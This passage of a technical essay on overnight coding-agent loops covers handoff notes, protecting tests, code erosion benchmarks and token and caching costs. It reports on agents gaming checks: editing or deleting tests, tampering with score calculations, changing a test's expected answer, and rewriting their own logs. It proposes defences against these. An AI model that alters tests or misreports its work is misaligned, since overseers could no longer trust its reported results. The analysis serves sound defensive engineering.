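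Anthropic evidently considers this a real risk. *Prompting best practices* advises developers to tell Claude that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable", and warns that the model sometimes focuses on passing tests rather than writing a general solution. Park and Choi summarise two related studies. *SpecBench* found that the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew steeply with task length, and *RewardHackingAgents* examined agents that tampered with the calculation of their own scores. Both concern how an agent obtains a false pass, but neither measures what later sessions do with an altered test.

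A written ban on editing tests is weak protection by itself, since agents can lose prohibitions in a summary or stop following them during a long session. The wording can also leave a test unprotected. VentureBeat quotes an example from Anthropic's advice on goal conditions, "no other test file is modified". In the date loop, that condition would protect every test except the date test, which the agent is trying to pass. The programmer should name the date test in the ban, and preferably keep a copy that the agent can't write to and have the harness restore the test from it before every check.

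Sometimes a test is wrong, and an agent that can't change it will be stuck. In its suggested prompt, Anthropic asks the model to report an incorrect test instead of working around it. In an unattended loop, the agent could write its objection to a file, leave the test failing and go on to another task. The programmer would decide in the morning whether the test is wrong.

### Code built on the fault

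The next night, the programmer has the loop add late fees, which should start the day after a bill is due. Because the parser stores 31 January as 30 January, the fee starts on 31 January instead of 1 February. The agent notices the early fee and makes the program wait two days before charging late fees on bills due at the end of a 31-day month, so the fees now start on the correct day.

Fixing the parser would now break them. The program would store 31 January correctly, wait two days and start the fee on 2 February. A later agent has to find both faults and repair them together, and nothing in the code shows that one was added to cancel out the other.

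*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader version of this problem by having agents extend their own programs in stages. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. At each checkpoint, the agent received the new specification and the files from the previous checkpoint, but none of the earlier conversation. The experiment therefore tested a fresh-context design in which old decisions survived only on disk.

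In one problem, the agent had to build a tool for searching source code. The first checkpoint required support only for Python, the second added JavaScript and C++, and the fifth added Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built its program around Python at the first checkpoint would have to rewrite much of it later. The agent couldn't see the tests, so it had to work out from the specification and the code whether an earlier choice still made sense.

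Orlanski and colleagues measured how far a program's complexity had become concentrated in a few difficult functions. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each added branch. A function's mass is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. "Structural erosion" is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and five 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the five small ones have a combined mass of 100, so the program's erosion score is 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67.

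Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose during 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent had handled seven command-line options with nearly identical blocks of code instead of moving the repeated part into its own function.

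The test results suggest that later checkpoints inherit faults as well as complicated code. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed all the tests of new requirements at 55 of 196 checkpoints (28.1 per cent), but it passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at only 29 (14.8 per cent). At the other 26 of those 55 checkpoints, the new work was right but something the specification had asked for earlier was broken. These faults were probably a mix of new regressions and faults that had survived from earlier checkpoints, but the totals don't separate them.

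Better instructions improved the code's initial quality more than its trend over later checkpoints. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where its code passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Of the GPT models tested with this prompt, only GPT-5.4 had code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

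The researchers also examined the histories of 473 open-source Python projects and found that erosion had risen in 53 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent of the agents' runs. The comparison is loose because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while many of the projects were large and well established, so a typical change affected little of the code. The study shows that a fresh context doesn't prevent code from deteriorating, but it had no group of agents that kept their conversations, so a persistent session might have done just as badly.

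A specification can carry errors in the same way. Anthropic told the planner in its application-building harness to avoid detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would spread to everything the other agents built. The generator could still make the same mistake, but it would have a better chance of noticing because it would be working directly with the code.

### Direction without a transcript

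An instruction file can steer a loop for many rounds even when the rounds share no conversation. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a program to improve over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Each session began with a fixed instruction file and the code and notes from the last saved version. The agent read the log of earlier sessions, made one change, tested it, recorded the result and saved its work.

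The researchers varied a short statement of values in the instruction file. One version, "openness", told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, and its opposite, "conservation", told it to be cautious. Other versions had one of two other sets of values, no values, or unrelated text of similar length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048.

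A randomly chosen openness run would beat a randomly chosen conservation run on the same task about 76 per cent of the time, averaged over the six tasks and counting a tie as half a win. On a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. The difference was statistically significant on four of the six tasks and close to zero on the 2048 task. The programs also differed in size, complexity and algorithms. The unrelated text had no detectable effect overall, so the length of the statement doesn't explain the results.

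In a shell loop, a false statement in a standing instruction file could be just as persistent. Huntley lets his agent add to AGENT.md, which it reads in later rounds. If the agent wrote there that date failures on this machine are harmless, every later round would start from that claim, including rounds unrelated to the original bug.

But the agents reread their values at the start of every session, so the study doesn't show how much the code alone shapes later work. A researcher could test this by removing the statement of values after the seventh session. If the openness and conservation programs kept developing differently, the difference would come from the inherited code and notes.

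In a variation where the agent could revise its own values, the differences narrowed because the best values did worse and the worst did better. This suggests that letting an agent edit its standing instructions can weaken a bad rule but may also weaken a good one.

### Notes that must help a retry

*AgentBrew* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) keeps a note only after it has helped an agent succeed. A small model called the student attempts a task. If it fails, a larger model called the teacher reads the failed attempt and writes a note containing a rule, a short checklist and a description of when to use them. The student retries the task with the note in its context. If it succeeds within a fixed number of retries, the note can go into permanent memory after a check for duplicates and quality. Otherwise, the teacher revises the note or the system discards it.

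The environment decides whether each attempt passed, so neither model judges its own work. Jiang and Huang call this cycle a Ralph loop, after Huntley's technique. They also found that notes have to suit the model that uses them. On two sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B did better with finished notes from retries in which it had been the student than with those from retries in which the stronger DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 had been the student.

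This filter would stop the note about time zones, because a retry that followed it would still return 30 January. But it has three weaknesses that matter for loops:

- A useless note can pass by luck. If the student has a 30 per cent chance of success on each retry without any help, a note that does nothing has a 66 per cent chance of surviving three retries. Running the same number of retries without the note would show whether it made a difference.
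- The filter can discard something true. "Time zones aren't the cause" is correct and useful, but the retry might still fail because the agent hasn't found the parser.
- The filter is only as reliable as the test. A note advising the agent to change the expected date would pass immediately if the agent could edit the test.

### A handoff that limits the damage

In a handoff, an agent should record what it observed separately from what it inferred, so that the next agent can reject a conclusion without losing the facts behind it. *Prompting best practices* similarly recommends that agents doing research tasks develop several competing hypotheses and track confidence levels in their progress notes.

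The agent should record each claim with its evidence, the time, and the version of the code, because a test result from before the time-zone edit may not hold after it. For a failed approach, the agent should record what it changed and what happened, so that the next agent can tell whether the whole idea was wrong or only one attempt at it.

Park and Choi would store all of this in an append-only log, where the agent can add entries but not change old ones, so that it can't rewrite its records to fit its current account. The harness can still produce a short summary of the present state, as long as it calculates the summary from the log by a fixed rule.

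An append-only log also preserves mistakes. A programmer who found the wrong diagnosis couldn't delete the three sentences and would have to add an entry withdrawing them. The harness would then need to show the withdrawal wherever the old claim appears. *AgentBrew* has a partial solution. Its system never deletes an approved rule but can rank it lower if it often does harm.

Park and Choi have an outside evaluator write its reason for rejecting a round to a file that the agent must read first in the next round. They also keep a list of the project's basic assumptions. At regular intervals, and whenever the results keep getting worse, the agent must state what the alternative would be if each assumption were wrong, and justify keeping or dropping it.

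For the date loop, the list might include "the parser is fine". The alternative is that the parser changes the date, and the agent would find no test in the log that rules this out, which should prompt it to run one. But an agent that never thought of the parser wouldn't have listed it, and Park and Choi acknowledge that the method is limited by the model's ability. The method may also lead an agent to reopen questions that earlier rounds had settled correctly.

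Few of these measures have direct evidence behind them:

| Measure | What it protects against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate observations from inferences | Guesses in notes | No direct test |
| Give evidence, time and code version for each claim | Guesses and outdated results | No direct test |
| Describe failed approaches and their results | Repeated attempts | Reduced copying of errors in Gumaan's small models |
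| Keep a note only after a successful retry | Useless or false notes | Tested as part of Jiang and Huang's system |
| Mark every feature as failing at the start | Stopping too early | Used by Anthropic, which gives no figures |
| Run a basic test before new work | False "done" marks and broken code | Recommended by Anthropic, which gives no figures |
| Keep tests where the agent can't change them | Altered tests | No comparison with unprotected tests |
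| Use an append-only log | Rewritten records | Advice from Park and Choi, not tested separately |
| Read the last rejection first | Ignored failures | Advice from Park and Choi, not tested separately |
| Challenge basic assumptions periodically | Errors in any of the files | Advice from Park and Choi, not tested separately |

Protecting the tests seems the best place to start, although no direct comparison of the measures exists. It takes little effort, and several of the other measures depend on it.

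With these rules, the agent in round one of the date loop could have replaced its three sentences with this entry:

```
Round 1, 6 October 2026, 22:20. Code version 4e1c.
Status: date test FAILING.

Observed
- "31 January 2026" returns 30 January (test run, 22:06).
- "15 January 2026" returns 15 January (same run).

Tried
- Changed the test's time-zone setup. Result was still
  30 January (22:15). Change undone.

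Guess
- Time zones. Low confidence: the change had no effect,
  and the 15 January date is correct.

Not checked
- The date parser by itself.

Next
- Give the parser "31 January 2026" directly.
```

The agent could have written every line of this without knowing the real cause. The heading "Not checked" helps a lot, because an agent that has to fill in that section can't easily claim that the parser is fine.

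An agent convinced by the time-zone theory might still leave out the 15 January result because it seemed irrelevant. The harness itself should therefore save the complete test output and put its location in the entry. It should also compare the code with the last saved version, so that the next agent doesn't have to trust the claim "Change undone" either.

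## What each design costs

A fresh session has to reread the notes and the code, which a persistent session avoids. But in a persistent session, the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every call, and the provider charges for all of it.

### Paying for the same history again

Call each such request a turn. Suppose the base prompt (the instructions, tool descriptions and task) has *b* tokens and every turn adds *a* tokens of agent text and tool output. The first turn sends *b* tokens, the second *b* + *a* and the third *b* + 2*a*. Over *n* turns, the total input is about

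*nb* + *an*²/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so a session that runs twice as long can cost nearly four times as much.

Now suppose the loop divides the work among *k* fresh sessions. Each starts with a handoff of *h* tokens and needs *r* extra turns to find out where things stand. The total is about

*k*[(*n*/*k* + *r*)(*b* + *h*) + *a*(*n*/*k* + *r*)²/2]

For example, if a night's work takes 200 turns, with a base prompt of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens added per turn, a single uncompacted session processes 44 million input tokens, of which 4 million are base prompt and 40 million are history. Its last request has about 418,000 tokens. Splitting the work into ten fresh sessions, each with a 5,000-token handoff and five extra turns, reduces the total to 12.5 million, or 1.25 million per session.

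That comparison favors restarting, because most harnesses would compact a session long before turn 200. If the harness compacts every 20 turns to a 5,000-token summary, the agent reads about 8.9 million tokens, and the calls that write the summaries read another 0.6 million. The total, 9.5 million, is less than the fresh sessions read. Restarting therefore uses far fewer tokens than an uncompacted session but may use no fewer than a compacted one.

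The result depends heavily on how many extra turns a new agent needs to orient itself. The ten fresh sessions would read 9 million tokens with no extra turns and 21 million with 15 extra turns each. The interval between restarts matters less. The total is lowest when each session does √(*r*² + 2*r*(*b* + *h*)/*a*) turns of useful work, about 12 in this example, but restarting every 12 useful turns instead of every 20 would save only about 5 per cent.

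### Cached input

Providers charge much less for text they have just processed. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the system stores the beginning of a request, called the prefix, and reuses it if the next request begins with the same text. A growing conversation benefits because each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end. But if anything near the beginning changes, everything after it must be processed again.

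Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 to write to the cache and $0.20 to read from it. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8, $10 and $0.20. On OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8, $10 and $0.40. The table applies these late-2026 prices to the same 200 turns of work, leaving out the agent's output:

| Design | Input tokens | Opus 5.5, no cache | Opus 5.5, cached | Fable 5.2, cached | GPT-6.2 Astra, cached |
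|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, uncompacted | 44.0M | $176 | $10.80 | $12.90 | $21.60 |
| Ten fresh sessions | 12.5M | $50 | $5.20 | $8.10 | $10.50 |
| One session, compacted every 20 turns | 9.5M | $38 | $4.10 | $6.50 | $8.30 |

The cached figures assume that no cache entries expire, that the base prompt stays cached across restarts and compactions, and that the summariser reads the old conversation from the cache. A new session can reuse the old session's cached base prompt because, as Anthropic notes, the cache is on the provider's servers, not in the agent's process.

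On Opus 5.5, restarting saves $126 a night without caching, but less than $6 with it. Caching also weakens Huntley's complaint that his loop is inefficient because it reloads the specifications every round. Reading 20,000 tokens of specifications from the cache costs less than half a cent, provided they haven't changed and come first in the prompt.

The prices also give a rough rule for what to keep in the context. Writing a token to the cache on Opus 5.5 costs as much as reading it 25 times, so if the agent will need a file again within about 25 turns, keeping it is cheaper than dropping and reloading it. The limit is 50 turns on Fable 5.2 and 12 or 13 on most older Claude models. With caching on Opus 5.5, the cheapest fresh session in the example does about 23 turns of useful work instead of 12.

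Some models make long sessions expensive even with a cache. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for Opus 5.5 across its whole million-token window, but Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. The uncompacted session would pass that threshold after about 40 turns. Its input would cost about $2.30 for the night, compared with $0.19 for the fresh sessions, which stay below the threshold.

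### When the cache expires between rounds

By default, Anthropic keeps a cached prefix for five minutes and renews it without charge each time a request uses it. It counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes to write leaves only about one minute to start the next. A slow test suite can easily take longer than that. LoopsBench, for instance, let a single command run for ten minutes.

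Suppose the cache expires in all nine gaps between ten rounds of 20 turns each. After each gap, the uncompacted session must rewrite its entire history to the cache, which grows from 60,000 tokens after round one to 380,000 after round nine. On Opus 5.5 this adds about $9.50, bringing the total to about $20.30. The fresh sessions must rewrite only the base prompt, so their total rises from $5.20 to $6.10.

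The compacted session's total rises from $4.10 to about $5.00 if the harness compacts before each gap. If it compacts afterwards, the summariser has to read the old conversation without the cache. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to compact at natural breaks between tasks, and in a loop the best time is just before a long test run.

A longer cache avoids most of the extra cost. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for a one-hour cache on Opus 5.5, which would cut the cost of the uncompacted session from $20.30 to about $12.10. OpenAI charges $20 per million tokens for a 12-hour cache on GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a question asked at night to be answered in the morning.

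### Dropping old tool results or summarising them

A persistent session can also save money by removing old tool output, as Anthropic's clearing tool does. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with summarising, using 500 software repair tasks. In the paper's early tests, tool output made up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average turn.

One group of agents kept the full history. For a second group, the harness replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions, a method called observation masking. For the third, another model call summarised 21 turns at a time and left the last ten intact. Every agent had up to 250 turns. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, whether or not the agent solved it:

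| Model | Full history | Old results masked | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

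Both methods roughly halved the cost in most cases, and masking was the cheapest of the three options in four of the five cases. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2025), JetBrains Research's own account of the study, says that neither method hurt the agents' ability to solve problems. The last row contradicts this, because Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on solved significantly fewer tasks under both methods. Its solve rate fell by nine percentage points with summaries.

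Summaries also made runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. They didn't test that explanation, but if it's right, an overnight loop that uses summaries may spend longer on a repair that can't succeed. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2 per cent of the cost, partly because the summariser could reuse very little from the cache.

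In a test on only 50 tasks, combining the two methods by masking old results and summarising only every 43 turns cost 7 per cent less than masking alone and 11 per cent less than summaries alone. The combination made the agent less cost-efficient when the researchers reused the settings from the separate methods instead of tuning new ones.

Masking may save less at late-2026 prices. Every turn, it replaces one more result, about ten turns back, so the latest ten turns no longer match the cache. In the 200-turn example, masking would cut the total input from 44 million tokens to about 14 million, but the harness would send about 3.8 million of those at full price. The input would cost about $18 on Opus 5.5, compared with $10.80 if the history were left alone. These costs are calculated rather than measured, but removing old results in large batches may be cheaper because the prefix would change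 less often.

Anthropic's clearing tool works in batches. It runs only when the context reaches a set size, and developers can also set a minimum amount to clear each time. Each of the eight documents in He's demonstration has about 41,000 tokens. Suppose the agent reads all eight, and the harness then clears all but the last three. On Opus 5.5 this would save about four cents on every later turn. But the three remaining documents would have to be written to the cache again because the text before them had changed, and that would cost about 60 cents. Clearing would pay for itself after about 15 turns, or later if the agent had to reopen a document.

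He treats clearing, compaction and memory files as remedies for different problems. Clearing suits agents that read large files they can fetch again, compaction suits long discussions, and memory files carry findings into a later session. She recommends starting with whichever matches the problem a developer sees, since each adds settings to tune. Her code also avoids an easy measurement mistake. Anthropic's basic input token count excludes cached tokens, so a developer who looks only at that number could mistake a cache hit for a shorter context.

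Appending to notes preserves their cached prefix, while rewriting a summary loses it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025), in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, used append-only notes in an agent for a Samsung phone, where keeping 10,000 to 20,000 tokens takes 500 megabytes to a gigabyte of memory. In tests with one simulated user, this agent chose the right tools for multi-step tasks somewhat more accurately than an agent trained to rewrite its summary. The model was far smaller than those in overnight coding loops, but the append-only log that Park and Choi recommend should have the same advantage.

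### Delay and engineering time

Reorientation takes time as well as tokens. If a turn takes 30 seconds, the 50 extra turns in the ten fresh sessions add 25 minutes to the night. Compaction also causes delays, because the agent waits while the model writes each summary. An expired cache slows both designs. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024) claims that caching can cut the delay on long prompts by up to 85 per cent.

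Providers' discounts for slow processing can be impractical for an overnight loop, because each turn depends on the result of the one before. OpenAI takes 30 per cent off some models for background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40 per cent off for eight hours. If every request took the full two hours, 200 turns would take more than 16 days. Anthropic's half-price batch service isn't available for its Managed Agents. Managed Agents sessions also cost $0.08 an hour while running, which adds only $0.64 to an eight-hour run.

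The time an engineer spends on the loop can easily cost more than the tokens. The engineer has to design the handoff for a fresh-context loop, or tune compaction and caching for a persistent one, and the settings may not transfer to another harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking worked best with a ten-turn window in the SWE-agent harness, but the same window performed badly in OpenHands, where they had to raise it to 58 turns. JetBrains Research explains that OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, so ten failures in a row would leave the agent with only errors in its window.

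In the cached Opus 5.5 example, ten fresh sessions cost about $5.60 less a night than the uncompacted session. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, it takes 18 nights of savings to cover one hour of work on the handoff.

### Cost per verified success

Comparing designs by cost per run is misleading because a cheap run can produce nothing usable. A fairer measure is cost per verified success, which is the total spent on all runs, including failed runs, evaluators and people's time, divided by the number of results that an independent check confirms. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*.

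In the JetBrains comparison, summaries cut the cost per task for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning by 55 per cent. Because the agent also solved fewer tasks, the cost per solved task fell by only 43 per cent, from $1.39 to $0.80. Masking lowered it further, to $0.66.

Li and colleagues report the average number of tokens billed per task on LoopsBench when the outer loop sends the agent back to finish the remaining work. Dividing by the share of tasks resolved gives the tokens spent per resolved task:

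| Model and harness | Tokens per task | Tasks resolved | Tokens per resolved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4P in Claude Code | 3.59M | 18.75% | 19M |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 6.91M | 25.00% | 28M |
| Kimi 2.6 in Claude Code | 2.02M | 6.25% | 32M |
| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 7.03M | 17.86% | 39M |
| GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent | 8.86M | 7.14% | 124M |

Kimi 2.6 used the fewest tokens per task of these models, but DeepSeek-V4P and Opus 4.7 used fewer per resolved task. The choice of harness affected token use even more than the choice of model. When both ran GPT-5.4, the simplest harness used about three times as many tokens per resolved task as Claude Code. Qwen3.6-Plus resolved 9.82 per cent of tasks both in Claude Code and in its developer's own harness, but used 39 per cent fewer tokens in Claude Code.

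These figures don't show which loop design is cheaper, because Li and colleagues give no token totals for the Ralph loop or the goal modes. The totals they do give combine input with output and don't separate cached tokens, and a token costs far more on some models than on others.

Failed rounds cost more as a persistent session gets longer. In the uncompacted example, the first round of 20 turns reads 0.8 million tokens and the tenth reads 8 million. With caching on Opus 5.5, the tenth round's input costs about $1.80, four times as much as the first. A round with fresh context costs about $0.50 whenever it runs. Detecting a stall at round seven therefore saves more in a persistent session than in a loop that starts each round fresh.

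When people's time is counted, a small difference in reliability can outweigh the entire token cost. Assuming the agent writes 16 per cent of the tokens in each turn, in line with the JetBrains figures, a night on Opus 5.5 costs about $12.10 in one uncompacted session and $7.70 in ten fresh ones, including output and handoff notes. If the fresh sessions succeed on 60 per cent of nights, the uncompacted session has to succeed on 94 per cent to match their token cost per success. But if a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, at a cost of $25, the uncompacted session needs to succeed on only 68 per cent of nights to match the fresh sessions' total cost per success. Token costs matter more in longer runs, such as the 12-hour chains that cost Lyu and colleagues $142 to $220 each.

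In its advertising, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. But an agent can finish a task without getting it right. A date loop that changes the test's expected answer to 30 January in round four would look cheaper than one that finds the fault in the parser in round six. Measured by cost per verified success, the first loop spent money on tokens without producing a success, and the programmer still has to find the altered test and run the loop again, which adds to the cost.
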